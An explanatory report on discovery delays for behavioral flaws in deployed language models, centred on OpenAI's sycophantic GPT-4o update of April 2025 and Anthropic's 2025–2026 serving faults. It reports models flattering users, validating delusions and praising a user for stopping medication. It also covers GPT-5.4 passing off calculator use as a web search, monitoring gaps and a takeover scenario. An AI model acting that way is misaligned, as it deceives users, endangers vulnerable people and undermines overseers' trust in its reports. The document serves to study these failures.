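# How long it takes to discover behavioral flaws in widely deployed language models

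## What counts as discovering a flaw in a released model?

A behavioral flaw is a recurring way in which a language model acts against its developer's stated intentions or its users' interests, such as flattering people who need correction or presenting an invented court case as real. The cause may be the model's training, the instructions that accompany it or the machines that run it. Developers have recognized some flaws only after release, sometimes within days and sometimes after months or years. Any comparison of these delays depends on what counts as discovery and when measurement begins.

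### How a model reaches its users

OpenAI trains its models in stages, as described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It takes a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on ideal answers written by people or earlier models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model answers prompts, a scoring process rates the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. These scores are the reward signals. OpenAI combines several of them, covering correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. A flaw can enter here without anyone making an obvious mistake. If one signal gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores and its weight goes up, the model becomes more agreeable, including where agreement is bad for the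 user.

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, but users interact with a larger system built around that file. The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. A router may select which of several models answers. Classifiers, usually smaller models that screen for forbidden content, may block a request or a reply. All of this runs on serving machines that have their own settings. Some people use the system through the provider's chat application. Others use it through an integrator, a company that builds a product or process on someone else's model. The integrator's software sends text to the provider and receives the model's answer through a programming interface, or API.

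Providers can change any of these layers without renaming the product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list many such updates. On March 16, 2026, the company changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases at the end of answers, but kept the name. In January it had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through the system prompt. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced ten documented releases by the Chinese developer DeepSeek over nineteen months, all under the single API name "deepseek-chat".

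Those changes were at least public. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users get and the provider does not disclose it. They count a new classifier or routing rule as an update even if the model's weights do not change. Eight of the nine providers they examined keep a public changelog, but the changelogs cover launches and prices much better than changes in the behavior of a model already in service. Seven of the nine offer both a chat application and an API, and none of them discloses which dated version the chat application is using at a given moment. So an outsider who notices a new flaw in a chatbot often cannot tell when it was introduced.

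With ordinary software, integrators test a new version of a component and adopt it when they choose, but a hosted model can change while their product is using it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists the possible effects: accuracy drops, the model refuses requests it used to accept, or its output no longer has the format that the next program expects.

The usual protection is a pinned version, a fixed copy of the model that a customer keeps using until the provider withdraws it. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID will not change. The promise does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the code that picks among likely next words), and Anthropic tells customers who notice new behavior on a stable ID that a change in this infrastructure is the most likely cause. Some names that look like pinned versions are aliases,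 which only point to one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, for example, the name "gpt-5.6" routes requests to "gpt-5.6-sol". Pinning protects an integrator from flaws in later versions but preserves the flaws in the pinned version until the provider retires it. OpenAI warns on its *Deprecations* page that it regularly retires older models after giving notice.

### What developers check before release

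The checks that OpenAI described in 2025 are a fair guide to common practice. The developer first runs offline evaluations, which test the new model on prepared tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, without real users, and compares the scores. These tests are easy to repeat and good at catching a loss of skill, but they can detect only the problems that somebody thought to test for.

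Spot checks catch some of what other tests miss. Experienced staff talk with the model for a while and judge whether it behaves as it should. They can notice an odd tone that no score captures, but a few people can hold only a limited number of conversations. Their verdict may also be just a feeling that something is off, which is hard to weigh against good test scores.

Safety evaluations test whether the model does serious harm. At the time, the ones that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for hallucination (plausible false statements presented as fact) and deception served more to track progress. The company also tests whether its most advanced models would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it employs red teams, people who try to provoke bad behavior in them. Red teams can find dangerous responses that ordinary use would almost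 never produce, but their results give little idea of how often milder problems will occur in ordinary use.

The last of the four is the A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new version and the rest keep the old one. The developer compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. This is the only test that involves the public, and it detects flaws that users notice and dislike. It misses flaws that users enjoy, which may even improve the new version's results, and flaws that users cannot notice, such as a wrong figure in a field they do not know.

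OpenAI has since added a further check. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI described how it takes recent real conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the results for misbehavior. One attraction is that the model has little reason to treat the exercise as a test. GPT-5.2 labeled about 5% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, the same share as for real traffic, and nearly 100% of some traditional test sets. The method has a floor, however: OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It can also miss badly above the floor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, report that their typical forecasts fell fairly close to the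 later rates, but that for one habit of GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and then measured 35.2. (The model was using a web browsing tool as a calculator and presenting this as a search.)

### Six dates in the life of a flaw

Computer security has dealt with a similar timing problem for longer. A 2015 framework names nine dates in the life of a software vulnerability, from the day a programmer introduces it to the day an organization installs the fix. Few of these dates become public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examines open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used. The records gave a date of public disclosure for 98% of them and a date for a fix for 15.7%. They didn't show when anyone reported the problem to the vendor or when the vendor acknowledged it for any of the vulnerabilities.

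Six dates are enough for language models. Suppose a developer updates its chat model on March 1, and the new version sometimes drops the last item when it copies a list.

| Date | What happens | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The first users receive the version with the flaw | March 1 |
| First sign | Somebody, or a monitoring tool, picks up something odd | March 4: a user complains on a forum |
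| Recognition | The developer accepts that the behavior is a fault | March 15: an engineer reproduces it |
| Cause found | The developer can explain why it happens | March 25 |
| Removal | The flawed version goes out of use | March 22: the old version returns |
| Public disclosure | The developer tells the public | April 2 |

The discovery lag is the time from release to recognition, here 14 days. The response time is the time from recognition to removal, here 7 days. Exposure is the number of responses or people the flaw affects before removal. If the model gives two million answers a day and drops an item in one of every thousand, the flaw affects 2,000 answers a day. Over 21 days the exposure is 42,000 answers, 28,000 of them before the developer knew about the flaw. Exposure also depends on how often the flaw occurs, so a short lag can still mean high exposure. At the same traffic, a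 flaw in every answer affects two million answers in one day, while a flaw in one answer per million affects 730 in a year.

The dates don't have to follow the order in the table. In the example, the developer restored the old version before working out the cause, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

This definition dates discovery to the developer's recognition of the flaw rather than to the user complaint eleven days earlier, mainly because a complaint alone changes nothing for other users. Developers of popular products receive complaints about everything, including things that work as intended, and a repair becomes likely only once somebody with the power to act accepts that a complaint describes a fault. The drawback is that the date depends on the developer's judgment and candor. If a company regards a behavior as a feature, the flaw stays undiscovered under this definition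 however many users object. For a fault that developers already know about at release, as they do with hallucination, the discovery lag is zero and all of the delay counts as response time.

The date of recognition is also the one companies are least likely to publish, as in the security records. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on answers in two of its settings, and by mistake shortened a third, called Extended. According to the release notes, it restored Extended on February 4, 25 days later. The notes don't give the date when OpenAI noticed the mistake, so the discovery lag could be nearly all of the 25 days or almost none. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. That version had been out for less than a week, so the lag must have been under a week too.

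Removal can be just as untidy, because copies of a model are hosted in several places. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Security researchers face a similar problem because some users never install updates. For that reason, *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, separates the time it took somebody to notice a flaw from the time in which an attacker could use it, and treats its figures for the second as a lower bound. Exposure figures for language models should also be treated as lower bounds wherever integrators keep using pinned versions.

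### The flaws that nobody has found

Discovery lag can be measured only for flaws that somebody has found, so averages are biased toward short lags. Suppose ten flaws are released on the same day, and developers recognize five of them after 10 days and the other five after 700. An observer who collects the known cases after a year will find five flaws with an average lag of 10 days, although the average for all ten is 355 days.

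More generally, if c is the time since release, a flaw with lag L is counted only when L ≤ c. The observed average is therefore E[L | L ≤ c], which can never be larger than the full average E[L]. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know how many such patients there are and can correct for them. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a language model has. The bias is worst for new models, since nobody can yet have discovered a flaw with a lag of four months in a model released three months ago. An apparent fall in discovery times from one generation of models to the next may therefore be due only to this bias.

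The missing cases matter more when some cases take far longer than most, as they do in security. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Householder and colleagues in which the median time until someone published a working exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91. A sample without the slow cases would have given roughly the right median but greatly underestimated the mean.

Public records also cause a smaller error in the other direction. They usually show when somebody wrote an event down, which is on or after the day it happened, so using a company's announcement as the date of recognition will overstate the lag for that flaw. Careful reading of the documents can reduce this error, but it can't recover flaws that are missing from them.

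*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formalizes the extreme case. If every measurement in use gives the same readings whether or not the system is failing, the expected time to detection is infinite. It becomes finite when somebody adds a new measurement, a person reads the outputs directly, or the harm becomes visible by itself. Bajaj sorted 36 publicly documented failures of AI products and classed 53% as silent, meaning they surfaced only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks to months later. The percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small and comes from a single independent researcher. The sample also has the selection problem, since it could not include failures that were still silent. Many undiscovered flaws may be rare or harmless, which would help explain why nobody has found them, but the known cases can't show whether this is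 true.

### The worry

Many products now rely on a few models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a flaw in one of them can spread to every application that depends on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had earlier compared this to a defective part shared by many makes of car or airplane. Delays in discovering flaws are of interest partly because people fear that the shared flaw might be serious misalignment, meaning that the model pursues ends its developers did not intend, and that the model might be in use in many systems before anyone notices the problem.

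The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described a world in which AI systems already run factories and data centers, write most code and make most trades before anything bad happens. AI systems also do most of the monitoring, and many of them might fail together. He did not know whether training against the bad behavior people catch would produce a system that behaves well or one that avoids only the kinds of bad behavior people are likely to catch. He thought that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence of it would probably come in advance.

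## How was the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 found within days?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had accepted that something was wrong, and by late Tuesday every user was back on an older version. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it within eight days of the release and reporters later interviewed the company's staff.

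### Five days in April

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday and Friday, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

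Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the example of a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported that when a Reddit user told the chatbot he was going to stop taking his medication, its answer began "I am so proud of you".

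OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which was quick because it required no new training. But new instructions could only reduce the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights. OpenAI therefore began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Free users got the old model back overnight, and paying users got it back during Tuesday.

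| Date in the life of the flaw | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| First sign | Before release: expert testers find the model "slightly off" |
| Release | April 24–25 |
| Recognition | April 27 at the latest |
| Removal | April 28–29 |
| Public disclosure | By April 28, in a post by Altman; OpenAI's first account follows on April 29 |
| Cause found | May 2, as an "early assessment" |

OpenAI took about three days to discover the flaw and about two to respond. Altman's remark about "glazing" (excessive flattery) could move the discovery date to Saturday or even Friday, but he was then describing a quirk to fix later, and the company hadn't yet decided that the update had to be withdrawn.

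Exposure is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update went to the default model, so it must have reached a large share of them, but OpenAI did not say how many answers were affected or how many people acted on those answers.

### How several good changes made a bad model

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines the promising ones and evaluates the resulting model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had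 been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.10 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.30 points higher. Add one new signal with 15% of the total weight, leaving 85% for the main signal, and the honest answer's lead is 0.85 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.04. Training still favors honesty. The result is the same if the developer adds only the other new signal. Add both, and the main signal keeps 70% of the weight:

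0.70 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.30 = −0.02

In this example, training now favors flattery, although each change passed when tested alone. This is only the simplest version of the mechanism, since the figures are invented and not every change in the real update was a reward signal. OpenAI has not published the actual weights. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

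The explanation comes from OpenAI, the only company able to check it. Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries agrees with it, though that may be weak confirmation. They describe teams reviewing the components of the update on the Monday and concluding that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these models closely on his blog, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

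### Why the checks before launch let it through

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including the ones that tested behavior, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. That research had not yet become part of the launch process.

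The A/B test missed the flaw, and the flattery probably helped the flawed version win. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for testing on real users, and the standout was one that staff called HH. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

The two accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though some felt that the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If that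 is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before release. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had good scores and happy test users, and that it launched the model despite the unease of a few experts. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and Willison thought that overruling the experts on the basis of metrics was the biggest mistake of the affair.

Two differences may explain why test users liked a model that the public then ridiculed. The A/B test averaged over all its participants, while the complaints after release came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not be typical. Test participants also saw only their own conversations, whereas the vocal users were posting screenshots, and flattery is probably less pleasant once people can see that everyone else gets it too.

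Several other things made this flaw easy to find. It showed up in ordinary conversations on any subject, and users could recognize it without expertise. Regular users could compare the new behavior with what they had seen a few days earlier. Some of the people complaining were also hard for OpenAI to ignore. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* names among them Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company during its leadership crisis.

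### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. It also planned to adjust training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

In its second account, OpenAI gave more detail about its launch process. It said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. It would also announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not done so in April, because it expected the change to be subtle.

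The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most, since a similar warning from testers could then stop a launch even when the metrics are good. It is also the hardest to verify, because outsiders can see whether release notes have improved but learn of a blocked launch only if OpenAI discloses it.

### The sycophancy that stayed

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. One of these came before the April update: GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to give up, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

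In March, Altman and other executives had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so the company did not see how common such conversations were.

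GG remained the default until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI therefore took more than three months to respond to the milder flaw, which Altman had acknowledged by April 28, compared with two days for the April update's excessive sycophancy.

Researchers had known about this milder sycophancy for years. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that language models trained for dialogue tend to repeat back the views that users state. Their test prompts were rather artificial, with users introducing themselves and their opinions before asking a question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried more natural requests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

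- They asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- They challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They hinted at a wrong answer while professing to be unsure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in the case of Llama 2.
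- They attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the error, even though each could name the right poet when asked.

The same researchers looked for a cause in the data used to train such assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

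Two papers from late 2026 complicate this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated cases where agreement was warranted from cases where the user was wrong. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often because the user was right. However, the preference was stronger for some prompts in Chatbot Arena, which is probably the collection closest to thumbs-up data because ordinary users vote on answers to their own prompts. When those users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries to study diverse values, the margin was slightly negative.

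*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models were already sycophantic after learning to imitate ideal answers, before any training on human preferences. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training, which raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models have only three to eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o may have developed differently. If the finding applies to GPT-4o, it would help explain why the rollback only partly worked. An extra reward signal can suddenly increase sycophancy, but removing it only returns the model to the level established by earlier stages.

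### What plaintiffs allege

Several lawsuits describe harmful sycophancy in GPT-4o well outside those five days in April. What follows are allegations, known here through press reports.

Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before an expected Google announcement. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports this claim and lists at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. One plaintiff, John Jacquez, says GPT-4o enthusiastically endorsed his delusional theory of the universe from September 2024. According to Soha's *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ảo giác từ ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese report on his suit, he says it got worse in April 2025, when ChatGPT began to remember his entire chat history,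 and that he began to recover only when the cooler GPT-5 arrived in August. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* covers a suit by a California woman. She alleges that in July 2025, more than two months after the rollback, she urged her former partner to stop using ChatGPT and get professional help, but he turned to GPT-4o, which certified that he was in the best of mental health.

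Lawyers choose cases for their severity, so these cases can't show how often GPT-4o behaved this way. They also can't establish what caused any particular breakdown. But if Jacquez's account is accurate, the model was reinforcing at least one user's delusions seven months before the update that made its sycophancy widely known.

### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances against sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes its figures. On a fixed set of messages chosen to provoke bad answers, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so by OpenAI's own measure, between a quarter and a third of the earlier sycophancy remained. The LessWrong analysis also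 warns that training against obvious flattery may produce flattery that people don't notice, which would improve a model's scores while making the problem harder to catch.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. In a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

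Current models are still more agreeable than people. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 put personal dilemmas to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they sided with the user 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The same preference skewed the results of OpenAI's A/B test. OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when it updated the free GPT-6 Luna model to flatter less, but the update also led to more factual errors, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

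The Meta study suggests that laboratory scores may also understate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out undue agreement, each tailored to an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. A program graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time in validation. When the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. Chat products with memory routinely supply this kind of information, so a developer that tests its model without user profiles will tend to measure less sycophancy than its customers get.

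### Did the system work?

On a favorable reading, OpenAI responded well. It recognized the fault in three days, removed it in two more and then explained it publicly with some candor. Willison compared the second account to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. Five days is respectable by the standards of engineers who run large services. They accept that some faults will get through any set of tests, and they put much of their effort into restoring service quickly.

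The information needed to stop the launch was available before it. OpenAI's experts had said that the model felt wrong. OpenAI could also have found or built a suitable test without much difficulty. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had published their code and data 18 months before the update. OpenAI had a working evaluation by the time GPT-5 came out, little more than three months after the rollback.

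Even allowing for some hindsight, OpenAI's decision to release the update was a failure. Waiting a week to examine the testers' concern would have done the company little harm, while launching meant trying the model on hundreds of millions of people, so even a fairly unreliable warning should have justified a delay. Testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off, and OpenAI has not said how many updates drew similar remarks and then turned out fine. If many did, overruling the testers in April was less careless than it now looks.

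Another reason people noticed the flaw within hours is that HH was much more flattering than GG, the version before it. Altman said GG was sycophantic too, but it had been in service for about four weeks without a comparable outcry. If OpenAI had reached HH's level of flattery through ten small updates, users would have had no sharp contrast to complain about, and each version would have passed an A/B test against a predecessor that was almost as flattering.

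## Why can faults that users report take weeks to confirm?

OpenAI accepted within about three days that its April 2025 update was too flattering. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took much longer to confirm two periods of degraded answers in 2025 and 2026, although users complained early in both. It later explained the first in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and the second in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code is a tool that lets the model edit a programmer's files and run commands.

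### Six faults in two postmortems

| Fault | Start | Fix | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (August 31) |
| 2025: corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | No figure; some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| 2025: errors in choosing the next word | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | No figure |
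| 2026: lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | No figure; most users kept the default |
| 2026: lost reasoning history | March 26 | April 10 | No figure; sessions left idle for over an hour |
| 2026: limits on answer length | April 16 | April 20 | No figure; Claude Code with three models |

All six faults arose in the serving machines or in the product around the model, not from the model's training, so Anthropic could remove them by reversing a setting or a piece of code. But the same model could fail on one request and answer the next one normally, which made the faults hard to identify.

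The routing fault began on August 5, when a few ordinary requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4, one that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). Those requests got worse answers. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its machines sent many more requests to those servers. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's cloud service the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

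The third fault of 2025 began with a problem found in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally discarded the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear.

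In the first change of 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. On high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that medium was much faster and only slightly less capable. It announced the change in a dialog box inside the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Because Anthropic already knew about this trade-off, the 34 days before it reversed the change were mostly the time it took to change its mind.

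The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. The program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. Instead, it kept clearing it every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The third change told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

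Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, so the routing fault took roughly three to four weeks to discover. These dates are accurate to about a day. *Model output quality* (2025), the status log Anthropic kept during the incident, lists the token-selection fault as running from August 26 to September 5, slightly later than the postmortem does. Some serving faults end much sooner. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions an earlier one in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

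### Why the complaints did not settle the matter

Both postmortems mention that the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. Users can expect 14 successes a week on average, but by chance 4.8% of them will get ten or fewer in a given week. Among 100,000 users, that is 4,800 people, some of whom will complain online even though the model hasn't changed. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests, spread evenly, would add only about one failure per user every nine weeks.

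Several faults can overlap, which makes users' reports contradict one another. In late August 2025, some people saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, others got code with obvious syntax errors or poorer work, and many noticed nothing. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, it did not at first suspect the traffic change it had made that day, because such changes were routine.

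Something similar may have happened in 2026. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also made users run through their usage limits faster, because the program had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have reused. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026), an Anthropic employee announced on March 26, the day this bug shipped, that users would reach their session limits sooner at peak hours. Users who saw their limits drain quickly could have attributed it to the announced change.

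Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, for example, the model may run the program, read the error message and fix the line. An evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success, although a user would have noticed the error. Privacy rules also limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures users reported.

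In 2026, many of Anthropic's staff were using a slightly different version of the product from the public's. An internal experiment and a separate change to how the program displayed Claude's thinking hid the reasoning bug in most of their sessions. Staff couldn't reproduce the bug at first, even in the public version, and took over a week to find and confirm its cause. The bug had already passed human and automated code review. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

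Even detailed evidence from users was open to dispute. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). As VentureBeat reported, she found that Claude had been reasoning less since February, stopping early more often and editing files before it had studied them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February update had hidden the model's thinking without reducing it. He attributed what users were noticing to two changes to default settings: one in February that let the model decide how much to think, and the effort change in March. Laurenzo was right that something had gone wrong, but the decline she measured began before any of the three changes that Anthropic later admitted were mistakes, and the hidden thinking may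 have distorted part of her measurement.

### How large a test has to be

Anthropic concluded that in 2025 it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The amount of noise is easy to calculate for a test that scores each task as a success or a failure. Suppose the old version succeeds on a share p of tasks, and the developer wants to detect a drop of d. It gives n tasks to the old version and n other tasks to the new one. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (the power). Each version then needs about

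n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

tasks. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 70% success and a drop of three percentage points, n is about 3,660.

Small drops take a lot of data to detect because the formula divides by the square of d. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests lowers the average by only 0.56 points (0.8% of 70).

| What has happened | Drop in the average | Tasks per version |
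|---|---|---|
| A general decline | 3 points | 3,660 |
| A fault ruins 0.8% of requests | 0.56 points | 105,000 |
| A fault touches 0.8% of requests, and the model recovers in three of every four | 0.14 points | 1,680,000 |
| A fault ruins 16% of requests | 11.2 points | 260 |

The third row shows why Claude's ability to recover mattered so much. The actual routing fault probably resembled that row more than the second, since a misrouted request usually got a worse answer rather than a useless one. A test of a few hundred tasks might have detected the fault in the worst hour of August 31, but only if it had run on the live service during that hour. Anthropic ran regular evaluations at the time and promised afterwards to run them continuously on its production systems. A small daily check would not have helped much, because with 50 tasks per version, only a drop of more than 25 points is likely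 to stand out.

A paired test needs fewer tasks because it gives both versions the same ones, which removes the luck of one version getting an easier set. What counts is D, the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d²

Suppose the new version fails on 5.5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 2.5% that the old one failed. Then D is 8%, the drop is still three points, and about 700 tasks are enough to detect it. If the two versions' results on the same task were independent, D would be 42% and the test would again need 3,660 tasks. D can't fall to zero, because language models choose their words partly at random and even an unchanged version will solve some tasks on one run and fail them on the next. With D at 8%, detecting the 0.56-point drop would still take about 20,000 tasks.

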